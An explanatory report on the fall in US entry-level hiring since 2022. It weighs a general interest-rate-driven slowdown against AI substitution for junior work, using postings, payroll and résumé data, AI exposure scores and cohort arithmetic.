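# Why entry-level job postings fell after 2022: general hiring slowdown or AI substitution for junior work

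## What happened to junior hiring after 2022, and the two explanations

An entry-level job, such as trainee accountant, junior programmer or call centre agent, requires little or no experience. These jobs have become harder to get in the United States since 2022, and researchers have reported a similar change in Britain. Entry-level hiring has fallen steeply in office occupations such as programming and customer service, where generative AI (software that produces text and code on request) can do many of the tasks.

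Economists disagree about the cause. One explanation is a general slowdown, in which hiring fell broadly and young workers lost most because they depend on new hiring to enter the workforce. The other is targeted substitution, in which employers cut junior roles in particular because AI can do the work or because they expect that it soon will. Entry-level jobs should return as hiring recovers if the first explanation is right, but many of them may not if the second is.

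### The fall in postings

Two series track total US job vacancies. For one of them, the Labor Department asks employers how many openings they have. Its count reached a record 12.3 million in March 2022, as the economy rebounded from the pandemic, and then fell to 6.9 million in March 2026. By October 2026 it had risen to 7.7 million, the most since May 2024, according to KSL's *Job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, most since 2024*.

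The job site Indeed tracks its job postings with an index set to 100 on 1 February 2020, just before the pandemic. Its research arm, Indeed Hiring Lab, put the index at roughly 160 in early 2022 and 101.0 on 30 June 2026. The index was 103.45 on 18 September 2026, according to *Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026), a series on FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data service.

Postings have dropped by more than a third since early 2022 but remain close to their February 2020 level, so much of the fall undid an unusual boom. The change varies widely by field. At the end of June 2026, software development postings stood at about 73, and marketing and data analysis were down by roughly 30 percent or more from the pre-pandemic level, while many healthcare and engineering fields were 30 percent above it.

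Indeed's index grew year on year in September 2026 for the first time since 2022, led by software development, banking and engineering, according to a joint outlook by Indeed and the employer-review site Glassdoor reported in *Economic expansions don't die of old age; they're murdered* (Gioino, 2026). But the growth has been in senior postings, which rose 19.2 percent from January 2025, while entry-level and mid-level postings each fell by about 4 percent. The similar fall in mid-level postings counts against the view that only entry-level jobs are disappearing.

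Hiring has recovered less than job postings. Employers hired 5.37 million people in October 2026, slightly fewer than in September, even as openings rose. Indeed Hiring Lab estimated in the summer that hiring was near its level of 11 years earlier, although the labour force had grown by nearly 13 million people. Layoffs are also low, and economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which workers tend to keep their jobs but job seekers struggle to find one.

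### The position of young workers

The New York Fed, which publishes the standard figures on graduates, defines early-career graduates as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Their unemployment rate rose from 3.6 percent in March 2019 to 5.6 percent in March 2026, then fell to 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the latest figure, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. The rate for all workers was 4.0 percent in November, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). Both rates are about half a point lower than in late 2025, so the gap between them has barely narrowed.

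In the third quarter, 42.5 percent of recent graduates with jobs were underemployed, meaning they worked in occupations that do not usually require a degree. That share edged up while unemployment fell. The New York Fed cautions that some of these jobs pay well or lead to better ones. The figure is therefore a poor measure of hardship.

Some of the weakness in the job market for recent graduates predates both explanations. For decades recent graduates had lower unemployment than the average worker, but they lost that advantage in early 2019, before the pandemic and well before ChatGPT. Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, showed this with yearly averages going back to 1990. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at June through August 2026 because they thought 2026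 might be the first year with enough AI in workplaces to show an effect. They found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

### The dates that matter

Much of the dispute turns on which came first, higher interest rates or usable AI.

- **16 March 2022.** The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, raised its interest rate to a range of 0.25 to 0.5 percent. It was the first rise since 2018, as ABA Banking Journal's *FOMC* (2022) noted.
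- **28 April 2022.** Sweden's central bank made its own first rise, from zero to 0.25 percent, which it announced in the Riksbank's *Repo rate raised to 0.25 per cent* (2022).
- **30 November 2022.** OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public.
- **1 March 2023.** OpenAI let other companies build ChatGPT's model into their own software, through a connection that programmers call an API.
- **July 2023.** The Federal Reserve made its last rise for more than three years.
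- **28 August 2023.** OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a version with the privacy and security terms that large companies ask for.
- **16 September 2026.** The Federal Reserve raised its rate again, to between 3.75 and 4 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026).

US job openings peaked in March 2022, when the Federal Reserve first raised interest rates and eight and a half months before ChatGPT was released. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), which uses online adverts collected by the data firm Lightcast, finds that postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022. ChatGPT therefore did not start the decline, but it could have deepened it later or kept postings from recovering.

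### Stocks, flows and cohorts

Studies of junior work often seem to contradict each other because one of them counts a stock and the other a flow. The stock is how many people hold jobs at a given moment. The flows are the hires and departures that change it:

stock at the end = stock at the start + hires − departures

Employment falls more slowly than hiring, so a fall in postings in the spring can show up as a fall in employment the following winter, and anyone who looks only at employment will date the slowdown too late. In an occupation with 1,000 workers where 20 leave and 20 join every month, employment stays at 1,000. If employers halve their hiring to 10 a month and dismiss nobody, while 20 people still leave, employment shrinks by only 10 people a month. It is 3 percent lower after three months and 12 percent lower after a year. Iscenko and Curto Millet interpret the drop in young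 people's employment after November 2022 this way, as the delayed result of a hiring freeze that had begun months before.

A cohort is a set of people who enter the labour market in the same period and meet the same hiring conditions. The graduates of 2021 looked for work in a boom, and those of 2023 did not. Unlike an age group, a cohort keeps the same members as they grow older. Someone who was 23 in November 2022 had left the 22-to-25 age group by June 2026, and nearly everyone in the group at the later date had joined it in between. Comparing the group at those two dates therefore means comparing different cohorts.

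### How researchers score AI exposure

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work generative AI could do or speed up, whether or not anybody uses it that way. Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock (2024) built the most common score in this debate by rating individual tasks and combining the ratings for each occupation.

The exposure scores are based on O*NET, a US government database that breaks each occupation into a list of tasks. Human raters and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, separately sorted every task into one of three groups. A task is E1 if a person with access to a language model alone could do it in half the time or less at the same quality. It is E2 if the model alone would not save that much time but additional software built on top of it could. All other tasks are E0, or not exposed. The "GPT-4 based" score uses GPT-4's ratings.

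The most common version, which they labelled β (beta), counts an E1 task in full and an E2 task as half:

β = (number of E1 tasks + 0.5 × number of E2 tasks) ÷ number of all tasks

An occupation with ten tasks, four rated E1, four E2 and two E0, scores (4 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6. Researchers then usually rank occupations by score and divide them into fifths, or quintiles. Iscenko and Curto Millet did this using the GPT-4 ratings and weighting all tasks equally.

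If AI halves the time a task takes, employers might need half as many workers, or the task might become cheap enough that customers want more of it. The exposure score, β, is the same in both cases. It is also the same for everyone in an occupation, so a newly qualified accountant and one with thirty years' practice have identical exposure. Any claim that AI threatens the newly qualified accountant more has to rest on other evidence, such as age, seniority or the kind of knowledge the job needs.

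### What each explanation claims

Iscenko and Curto Millet, both economists at Google, make the most direct case for a general slowdown. Higher interest rates make expansion expensive, and the cheapest way for a firm to save is to stop filling vacancies. In good times, firms poach staff from each other, people move up, and openings appear below them. When hiring stops, workers also stop quitting, and the openings at the bottom disappear. This can happen without AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that the low rate of hiring hurts young graduates across industries, including those that employ few of them, and that the information sector, where AI is often suspected of causing job losses, employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates.

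They also doubt that firms could have moved so fast. In software engineering and customer service, the two main examples of AI's effect, almost half of the fall in young people's employment had happened by June 2023, before ChatGPT Enterprise existed. In late 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large US businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months. This is a strong objection to the idea that companies had already given junior work to AI. It is a weaker objection to the idea that some managers held off hiring because of what they expected AI to do, since they could leave a post empty without adopting it.

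The leading evidence for targeted substitution is a Stanford study that uses records from ADP, a payroll company. In its latest revision, young workers' employment in highly exposed occupations is about 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, suggest that juniors may be more affected because they bring mostly codified knowledge, the kind found in the textbooks and manuals that language models also learned from. Experienced staff have tacit knowledge, gained through practice and mentoring, which AI has more difficulty reproducing. The gap has also kept widening since interest rates peaked, which rates alone do not easily explain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues nonetheless call their results descriptive and say that they cannot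 yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

Both explanations can be partly true. According to *What is really happening to jobs?*, an overview from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), forces other than AI plausibly drove the decline around 2022, such as interest rates, pandemic over-hiring and remote work, which makes newcomers harder to train. A direct effect of AI is easier to believe by 2024, when the technology was better and more firms used it. The two causes can also combine, because a firm that has to leave some jobs unfilled may choose those whose tasks a chatbot can do.

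LinkedIn figures that Iscenko and Curto Millet cite put entry-level hiring in July 2025 at 23 percent below its pre-pandemic rate, and overall hiring at 18 percent below. The 5-point gap could overstate or understate AI's effect. Young workers lose more than others in ordinary downturns, so the slowdown might account for the entire 23 percent drop. But if AI also reduced the hiring of experienced people, it caused some of the 18 percent drop. Separating the two effects requires an estimate of how much a slowdown without AI would have reduced junior hiring, and most of the research tries to produce one.

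The table sets out what one would expect to see if each explanation were the whole story.

| | General slowdown | Targeted substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the fall | Starts with the rate rises of spring 2022 and eases as hiring recovers | Starts after November 2022 and grows as AI improves and spreads |
| Junior against senior postings | Fall roughly together within an occupation | Junior postings fall further than senior ones in the same occupation |
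| Hires against layoffs | Hires fall for all kinds of work; layoffs may stay low | Hires of juniors fall in particular; layoffs may stay low |
| Exposed against less exposed occupations | Both fall, and exposed ones fall further only if they are more sensitive to interest rates or other shocks | Exposed occupations fall further, above all for juniors, even among firms facing the same conditions |
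| Adopting against non-adopting firms | Similar firms cut junior hiring alike, whether or not they use AI | Adopters cut junior hiring more than similar non-adopters |

Some rows separate the two explanations better than others. Comparing hires with layoffs helps little, because an employer who replaces junior work with AI can stop recruiting, just as one short of money would. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers' employment losses come mainly through reduced hiring, which is also how the low-hire, low-fire market affects everyone else. Timing is more informative, because a fall in postings that began before ChatGPT's release counts against AI as the first cause. But a later fall in employment could have either origin, since employment responds slowly to changes in hiring.

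The last row looks the most decisive because it compares firms in the same economy, but firms choose whether to adopt AI, so adopters may differ from other firms in size, industry or recent growth. In research on this question, an adopter is a firm that shows some direct sign of using generative AI, such as advertising for someone to introduce it. A firm that stopped hiring juniors merely because it expected AI to do their work would therefore count as a non-adopter, which would make the comparison understate AI's effect.

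## Choosing what to count: postings, hires or employment, and who is junior

Whether AI seems to have reduced junior hiring can depend on what researchers count. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) applies the same AI exposure scores to Swedish job adverts and employment records. Adverts declined broadly from the time of the Riksbank's rate rise, with at most a small extra fall in exposed occupations after ChatGPT. But in the employment records, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers.

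The two results are compatible. Swedish adverts do not record who gets the job, so their number could stay the same while employers hire people of 30 instead of 23, which is roughly what Lodefalk and colleagues suspect. But one analysis covers adverts for workers of every age and the other splits employees by age, so it is hard to say how much of the contrast comes from counting people instead of adverts and how much from looking at young workers separately.

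### What postings, hires and employment record

A posting appears when an employer starts looking, so postings change before hires and employment do. They also reflect what employers want, regardless of how many people apply. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found that junior employment fell at firms adopting AI and that postings dropped at the same time. This suggests the firms wanted fewer juniors rather than being unable to find them.

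Hires count the people who start work, but hiring can fall without shrinking the workforce, because when fewer people quit, employers have fewer jobs to refill. Employment measures the net result, but it changes late and combines several causes. A firm's junior headcount falls when juniors leave, when it hires fewer of them, and when it promotes them. Hosseini and Lichtinger could separate these causes because they followed each person from one position to the next.

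| Outcome | Speed | Coverage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postings | Fastest | Jobs that employers advertise online | Whether anyone got the job, and who; jobs filled through contacts |
| Hires | As people start work, though résumé data arrive late | New starters in the source's records | Departures, and so whether the workforce grew |
| Employment | Slowest | Everyone on the payroll or register | Which flow caused a change |

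The gap between job openings and hires doesn't measure how many openings go unfilled, because openings are a stock and hires are a flow. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Arizona senator warns ‘ghost jobs’ are warping labor data*, compared the 7.6 million openings that US employers reported for April with their 5.1 million hires and concluded that roughly one in three advertised positions did not lead to a hire. But the Labor Department counts openings on the last business day of the month and hires over the whole month. If every opening led to a hire after about a month and a half, employers making 5.1 million hires a month would have about 7.6 million openings at any moment. The two figures are therefore consistent with employers filling every job.

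### The four main data sources

Lightcast collects job adverts from more than 220,000 websites, removes duplicates and extracts details such as occupation, skills and years of experience. Iscenko and Curto Millet used 238 million of its US adverts, from September 2019 to August 2025. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) used 407 million from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. In the New York Fed study *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?*, Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026) also used Lightcast data and found little sign of a distinct AI-driven fall in postings.

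One job advert can cover several vacancies, so counting adverts can give a different result from counting vacancies. Lodefalk and colleagues collected 4.6 million adverts from Platsbanken, Sweden's largest recruitment site, covering January 2020 to February 2026. Each advert states its number of vacancies. In the quarter of occupations least exposed to AI, the average occupation had about 100 adverts a month for 257 vacancies, compared with 181 adverts for 259 vacancies in the most exposed quarter. Counting adverts therefore makes employers in the most exposed occupations appear to recruit almost twice as much, although the two groups have nearly the same number of vacancies per occupation.

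Until 2007, Swedish law required private and local government employers to advertise on Platsbanken, but since then they have been free to use other sites instead. If employers of programmers and economists switched, Platsbanken adverts in exposed occupations would fall for reasons unrelated to AI. As Lodefalk and colleagues point out, that would exaggerate AI's effect on postings, so their finding of little effect is more believable.

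Revelio Labs assembles career histories from online profiles, mostly on LinkedIn. Lambert and Schindler used its data on 243 million new hires in the same four countries, and Hosseini and Lichtinger used it to follow about 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. Managers and professionals are over-represented on LinkedIn. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared their sample with official statistics and found that this over-representation hardly changed between early 2021 and early 2025, so it should not create a false trend.

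A bigger worry is that people often add a new job to their profile months after starting it. Hosseini and Lichtinger first downloaded their data in May 2025, then downloaded the positions again in April 2026 to capture late updates. If people in junior jobs are slower to update than experienced staff, the latest months of any résumé study will show a fall in junior hiring that shrinks as the updates come in. Lambert and Schindler also leave out five occupation groups, including education and social services, because employers there often hire centrally or because the exposure scores do not cover them. Many graduates find their first jobs in those fields.

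*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that first appeared in August 2025, uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms with more than 26 million workers in total. The August 2026 update covers 3.5 to 5 million of those workers each month, all at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Because these are administrative records, they don't depend on workers updating a profile. But job titles are missing for roughly 30 percent of the sample, and where possible Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill in the title the same worker had in another month.

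The sample also differs from the economy as a whole. It includes only full-time workers. It overrepresents large firms, manufacturers, wholesalers and occupations with high AI exposure, and underrepresents shops, hotels and restaurants. Because a firm has to be present throughout, the sample leaves out start-ups founded after January 2021 and firms that closed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers is larger in this sample than in national surveys.

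### Who counts as junior

Brynjolfsson and colleagues define early-career workers as those aged 22 to 25. Researchers using Revelio's data rely on a seniority label instead. Revelio scores each position on the job itself (title, firm and industry), the person's work history and the person's age, then averages the three scores and sorts positions into seven levels. Lambert and Schindler count the bottom two levels as junior, as do Hosseini and Lichtinger.

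At the average firm in Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample, juniors make up 55 percent of staff and 67 percent of new hires, so the label must include many people who are well past the start of their careers.

Lambert and Schindler count a job advert as junior if it asks for three years' experience or less. Iscenko and Curto Millet use the seniority labels (junior, intermediate or senior) that Lightcast infers from the job title and description. Four hypothetical workers show how much these definitions differ.

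| Worker | Aged 22 to 25 | Revelio's two lowest levels | Advert asking for three years or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate of 23 in a first job as an analyst | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Former teacher of 38 starting as a trainee accountant | No | Probably | Yes |
| Programmer of 25 with five years' experience, hired to lead a team | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Receptionist of 50 moving to the same job elsewhere | No | Probably | Usually |

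The differences matter most when the job market is slack. Suppose employers keep all their entry-level jobs but, with more applicants to choose from, give them to 28-year-olds who already have experience. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds falls, while the number of junior adverts stays the same. An analyst who measures by age may blame AI, although employers have not removed any junior work. Counts of junior adverts can also mislead, because employers can ask for more experience when applicants are plentiful and less when they are scarce, without changing the job.

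Junior employment could also appear to fall, without any real decline, if firms renamed junior posts or Revelio's algorithm began to sort them differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked job-title words such as "assistant" and "director" and the average experience of each group, and found no meaningful shift at AI-adopting firms relative to others. Lambert and Schindler repeated their advert analysis with cut-offs from one year to six, and the results changed little.

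### Adverts that do not state experience

Most job adverts do not say how much experience the employer wants. In Lightcast's data, the experience field is empty for 54 to 55 percent of adverts in the United States, 60 percent in Canada, 75 percent in Britain and 80 percent in Australia.

Adverts that don't state the experience required leave a lot of room for error in estimates of the junior share. If 45 of 100 adverts state a number of years and 18 of those ask for three years or less, the junior share among those 45 is 40 percent. The true share across all 100 could be anywhere from 18 percent, if none of the other 55 is for a junior job, to 73 percent, if all of them are.

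Lambert and Schindler do not treat a blank as zero experience. They use a method called inverse-probability weighting, which works in three steps:

1. They estimate, for each advert, the probability that an advert like it would state a figure, given its length, its detailed occupation, the website it came from and the month.
2. They keep only the adverts that do state one, and weight each by one divided by that probability. An advert with a probability of 0.25 counts as four, and one with a probability of 0.8 counts as 1.25.
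3. They rescale the weights so that these add up to the observed number of adverts in each occupation group and quarter.

As a result, in places where employers rarely mention experience, the few adverts that mention it represent the many that don't. The method is right only if, among adverts alike in length, occupation, website and month, jobs advertised without an experience figure require as much experience as those advertised with one. Lambert and Schindler observe that adverts for jobs requiring no experience very often omit the figure, which suggests that adverts without one are for more junior jobs. If so, their estimate of the junior share is too low.

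A constant error in the level would not matter much, because their design compares changes over time. The proportion of blanks varied only modestly between 2017–2019 and 2023–2025. But a change in which employers leave the field blank would damage the comparison, and generative AI could have caused such a change.

### How AI changes the adverts themselves

Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, ran a randomised experiment on an online marketplace for remote work. Some employers wrote their job adverts as usual, while others could type a sentence or two and have a language model write a first draft. Employers with that option were 19 percent more likely to post a job and spent 44 percent less time writing, but the number of matches did not increase.

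Posts written with AI were 15 percent less likely to lead to a hire, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*. The 19 percent increase in posts and the lower success rate almost cancel out, leaving about the same number of hires (1.19 × 0.85 = 1.01). The additional posts came from employers who were less intent on hiring, some of whom only wanted to see who might apply.

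The marketplace differs from corporate recruitment. Its jobs range from short gigs to full-time assignments, and every employer in the experiment was posting there for the first time. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), an earlier draft about the same experiment, gives the sample as 181,962 employers over six weeks in mid-2023. Only 25 percent of first-time employers there normally publish an advert they have begun, compared with 92 percent of employers who have posted before. An established company therefore has little room to publish a larger share of the adverts it begins, though easier drafting might lead it to begin more.

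If AI drafting had the same effect across the wider market, postings would overstate demand and hide some of any harm AI did to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give this as one reason for preferring payroll records. The problem is smaller when comparing junior with senior postings, because AI drafting would distort the comparison only if employers used it more for one kind than the other. The experiment did not test whether they do.

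AI drafts also affect the experience field. MIT Sloan contrasts an advert for a programmer with four or more years' experience who knows Python and Julia with a typical AI version, which asks for an experienced go-getter with a background in software engineering and doesn't specify a number of years. If employers in exposed occupations use such drafts more than others do, the field will be left blank more often in those occupations, for senior as well as junior jobs. Lambert and Schindler are partly protected from this problem because they also have separate data on hires, which do not depend on the wording of adverts.

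### Adverts that lead to no hire

Some employers have always advertised jobs that they did not mean to fill soon, now widely called ghost jobs. There are no official figures on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Ghost" Job Postings* (2025). Some arise by accident, when a job board automatically copies an advert and the copy stays up after the employer has hired someone and taken down the original. Lightcast's removal of duplicates should catch many of these copies, but it cannot detect adverts that employers post only to see who applies.

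Popular estimates of ghost jobs are poor, and many come from firms that sell hiring services and disclose little about their methods. Grigera Naón quotes a figure of 40 percent from a survey by the career site Resume Builder. That figure is the share of employers that had advertised at least one ghost job in a year, so a company with one ghost job among 500 adverts counts the same as a company whose adverts are all ghost jobs.

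Ng (2024), in *Why is it so hard to find a job now?*, tried to measure ghost jobs better using 269,347 interview reviews from Glassdoor. Ng had ChatGPT classify reviews as signs of a ghost job or not, then used the results to train a smaller model that could process all of them. The method suggests that up to 21 percent of adverts may be ghost jobs, with a higher share in larger firms and specialised industries. But nobody could check whether the vacancies existed, and a slow, vague interviewer may simply have been bad at interviewing. The reviews also miss every ghost job for which the employer interviewed no one.

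According to a figure that Ng quotes from Lisa Simon, chief economist at Revelio Labs, one job advert in five led to no hire in 2018, and one in two in 2024. At those rates, 100 adverts produced 80 hires in 2018 and 50 in 2024, so hiring could fall by more than a third while the number of adverts stayed flat. Firms sometimes cancel posts or fail to find anyone, so not all the unfilled adverts are ghost jobs. If adverts that lead to no hire are more common in specialised work, which usually requires experience, they inflate the senior count most and lower the junior share of postings without any change in hiring.

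The Labor Department's count of openings is probably less vulnerable. It includes a job only if a specific position exists, work could start within 30 days and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. Ng objects that nobody can verify employers' answers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the answers are confidential, so an employer gains nothing by inflating them. But the department does not divide openings by seniority, so its count cannot show what happened to junior openings.

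### Shares and numbers

Researchers often study the junior share of postings or hires because a general slowdown that cuts junior and senior recruitment in the same proportion leaves that share unchanged. But the share can also fall because senior recruitment rises, even if junior recruitment stays the same.

| | Junior postings | Senior postings | Junior share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 60 | 40% |
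| Senior recruitment grows | 40 | 85 | 32% |
| Both kinds shrink, junior faster | 24 | 51 | 32% |

The share drops by 8 points in both cases, but newcomers have as many openings as before in one case and 40 percent fewer in the other.

The same thing happens in real data. Lambert and Schindler's monthly hiring counts imply that the junior share fell by about 9 percentage points in the United States and 7 in Canada between 2017–2019 and 2023–2025. Yet the number of junior hires fell by 28 percent in the United States and only 14 percent in Canada, where senior hires rose by 21 percent.

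## How a general hiring freeze shrinks the youngest age group

Workers leave an age group as they get older, and the youngest group has few workers below it to replace them, so its size depends on new hires. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that this alone can make a general slowdown look, in counts of workers by age, as though employers had singled out the young. Counts of junior job postings don't have this problem.

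### A one-year freeze

Suppose a professional occupation has 1,000 workers at every age from 22 to 65. For one year, employers hire nobody and lay nobody off. By the end of the year, everyone is a year older, the 65-year-olds have retired, and no new 22-year-olds have joined.

| Age group | Before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | 4,000 | 3,000 | −25% |
| 26–30 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
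| 31–40 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 41–65 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 0 |
| All | 44,000 | 43,000 | −2.3% |

Each age group loses 1,000 people who pass its upper age limit. The older groups each gain 1,000 from the group below, but the youngest gains nobody. Its 25 percent fall comes entirely from a freeze that applies equally to all ages.

The size of the fall also depends on the age range the researcher chooses for the youngest group. If that group covered ages 22 to 30, the same freeze would produce a fall of 11 percent.

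### Smaller and longer cuts

Employers rarely stop hiring altogether. Suppose instead that hiring falls by a share c and stays there for T years, and that everyone still enters the occupation at 22. After T years, T of the four ages in the youngest group hold a cohort that is short by c, so:

loss at ages 22–25 = c × T ÷ 4, for T up to 4

After four years all four ages are short, and the loss stays at c however long the weak hiring lasts. The short cohorts then start moving into the next group, which is five years wide:

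loss at ages 26–30 = c × (T − 4) ÷ 5, for T between 4 and 9

If hiring falls by 20 percent, the youngest group is 5 percent smaller after one year, 10 percent after two and 20 percent after four. The 26-to-30 group does not shrink until the fifth year, when it loses 4 percent. If hiring recovers fully after the fourth year, the youngest group returns to its original size by the eighth. The 26-to-30 group is then 16 percent smaller than it was, because four of its five ages are cohorts from the years of reduced hiring.

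Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers at 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent in June 2026. By the formula, a hiring shortfall of constant size would also widen the gap for four years, so the increase need not mean that the shortfall grew. If hiring in exposed occupations had run 21.5 percent below the level needed to keep pace since April 2022, the gap, measured from November 2022 as theirs is, would be about 15 percent and 19 percent on those dates.

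The match is only rough support, because other starting dates fit almost as well. If the shortfall began in January 2023, it would have to be about 22 percent, and the gap in July 2025 would be 14 percent. Either way, the gap can widen without an effect that gets stronger each year, but only if hiring stayed low for more than three years. Anyone who attributes the gap to a general slowdown also has to explain why hiring stayed low in these occupations in particular.

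By the same arithmetic, if hiring stays at its lower level, the gap should stop growing four years after the shortfall began, between spring 2026 and the start of 2027. If it is still widening well into 2027, hiring of young workers in exposed occupations must have worsened further.

### Late entrants and people who leave

Not everyone starts at 22. Suppose instead that each year's entrants are split evenly among ages 22, 23, 24 and 25. The occupation then has fewer 22-year-olds than 25-year-olds, so a larger share of the youngest group ages out each year and a hiring cut shrinks the group sooner. The cut also reaches the next age group sooner, because someone not hired at 25 is missing from the 26-year-olds a year later.

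| Years of hiring 20% lower | Ages 22–25, all enter at 22 | Ages 26–30, all enter at 22 | Ages 22–25, entry spread over 22–25 | Ages 26–30, entry spread over 22–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5% | 0 | −8% | 0 |
| 2 | −10% | 0 | −14% | −1% |
| 3 | −15% | 0 | −18% | −3% |
| 4 | −20% | 0 | −20% | −6% |
| 5 | −20% | −4% | −20% | −10% |

US postings peaked a little over four years before summer 2026, so the fourth row is the one to compare with current data. By then, a 20 percent cut in hiring should have shrunk the youngest group by the full 20 percent and the 26-to-30 group by 0 to 6 percent. Workers over 30 should be unaffected.

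The ADP payroll records show a similar pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare employment growth since November 2022 in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. Among firms present in the data since 2018, growth in the most exposed fifth was lower by 18 percentage points at ages 22 to 25, 5 points at 26 to 30 and 1 point at 31 to 34. The 5-point gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the larger set of firms present since 2021, the gaps are 19, 7 and 3 points, and the 7-point gap is statistically significant.

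Targeted substitution, in which AI replaces the least experienced workers, would produce a similar age profile, with the largest losses at ages 22 to 25, smaller losses at 26 to 30, and few after that. The profile is therefore consistent with ageing out but does not rule out AI. Even if AI led employers to hire fewer people of every age in exposed occupations, the youngest group would still shrink most, so a loss concentrated among the young does not show that employers prefer AI to juniors in particular.

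The model so far also leaves out people who quit or lose their jobs. In a general slowdown, hires and departures both fall, and the effect depends on how far each falls. Suppose two age groups have 1,000 workers each. Among those aged 22 to 25, 250 age out each year and 300 leave their employer, so firms need 550 hires to keep the group level. Among those aged 41 to 49, workers ageing in replace those ageing out, so firms need to replace only the 150 who leave. Now suppose hires and departures both fall by 20 percent.

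| | Ages 22–25 | Ages 41–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Hires | 440 | 120 |
| Departures | 240 | 120 |
| Net loss from ageing | 250 | 0 |
| Change in the group | −50 (−5%) | 0 |

The young group loses 5 percent in the first year, which equals c × T ÷ 4, and the older group stays level. Among older workers, fewer departures fully offset fewer hires, but young workers still age out of their group. The youngest group therefore shrinks when firms hire and fire little, even if employers apply the same restraint to everyone.

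### Why exposure needs a further explanation

Workers age out of the youngest group in every occupation. If hiring fell by the same share everywhere and everyone started at 22, that group would shrink by the same percentage among roofers and programmers. Employment of young workers would fall relative to that of older workers in each occupation, but the drop would be no larger in occupations more exposed to AI.

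Iscenko and Curto Millet recognise this and add that hiring slowed most in the exposed occupations. They attribute that to interest rates, and note that postings for exposed occupations also dropped more in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason. But in the payroll records Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, hiring rates fell less during the pandemic in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, and departures fell more. Postings and hires are different measures, but the disagreement makes it harder to claim that exposed occupations always lose more when the economy weakens.

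The explanation depends mostly on the second claim. By the arithmetic above, hiring in exposed occupations must have been, for more than three years, about a fifth below the level needed to keep pace with less exposed ones. As workers age out of the youngest group, that shortfall shrinks the group, but the same would happen if AI caused the shortfall.

A gap between more and less exposed occupations can also arise when hiring falls by the same share in all of them. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. Suppose one occupation hires graduates at 22, another hires school leavers at 18, and both cut hiring by 20 percent for four years. The graduate occupation would then have 20 percent fewer workers aged 22 to 25. The other would have just as many as before, because workers of that age started before the cut, and its entire loss would fall on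 ages 18 to 21. A researcher who looked only at ages 22 to 25 would find a 20-point gap, although employers had cut hiring equally. In practice both kinds of occupation hire at several ages, so the effect would be smaller.

### Hires and departures in the payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the ADP data to measure hires and separations directly. They count a hire when a worker appears at a firm that did not employ that person the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from a firm's payroll. To get annual rates, they add up each flow over twelve months and divide by the size of the group a year earlier. A hiring rate of 0.4 means that firms hired 40 people over the year for every 100 they employed at its start. They calculate the rates each January, by age group and exposure fifth, for firms present since January 2018.

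By 2022, hiring and separation rates had largely returned to their pre-pandemic levels. Since then both have fallen at every age and in both the most and the least AI-exposed occupations, as the general-slowdown explanation predicts. Young workers' separation rate fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in less exposed ones, but their hiring rates in the two groups diverged after 2022. Exposed firms are hiring fewer young workers rather than pushing them out faster than other firms do.

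Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, also found that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds shrank in the industries and states most exposed to AI mainly because employers hired fewer of them, using records that employers file with the government. By contrast, a California Policy Lab study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees, using California's unemployment insurance claims.

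Separations in these records include both resignations and dismissals, so the fall in separations may hide some change in layoffs. Low hiring may also partly result from low departures, since a firm whose staff stay has fewer posts to refill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that hiring and leaving affect each other. But low departures do not account for the gap. If the departure rate of exposed young workers fell at least as much as that of other workers, and their numbers still dropped, then hiring fell by more than departures did.

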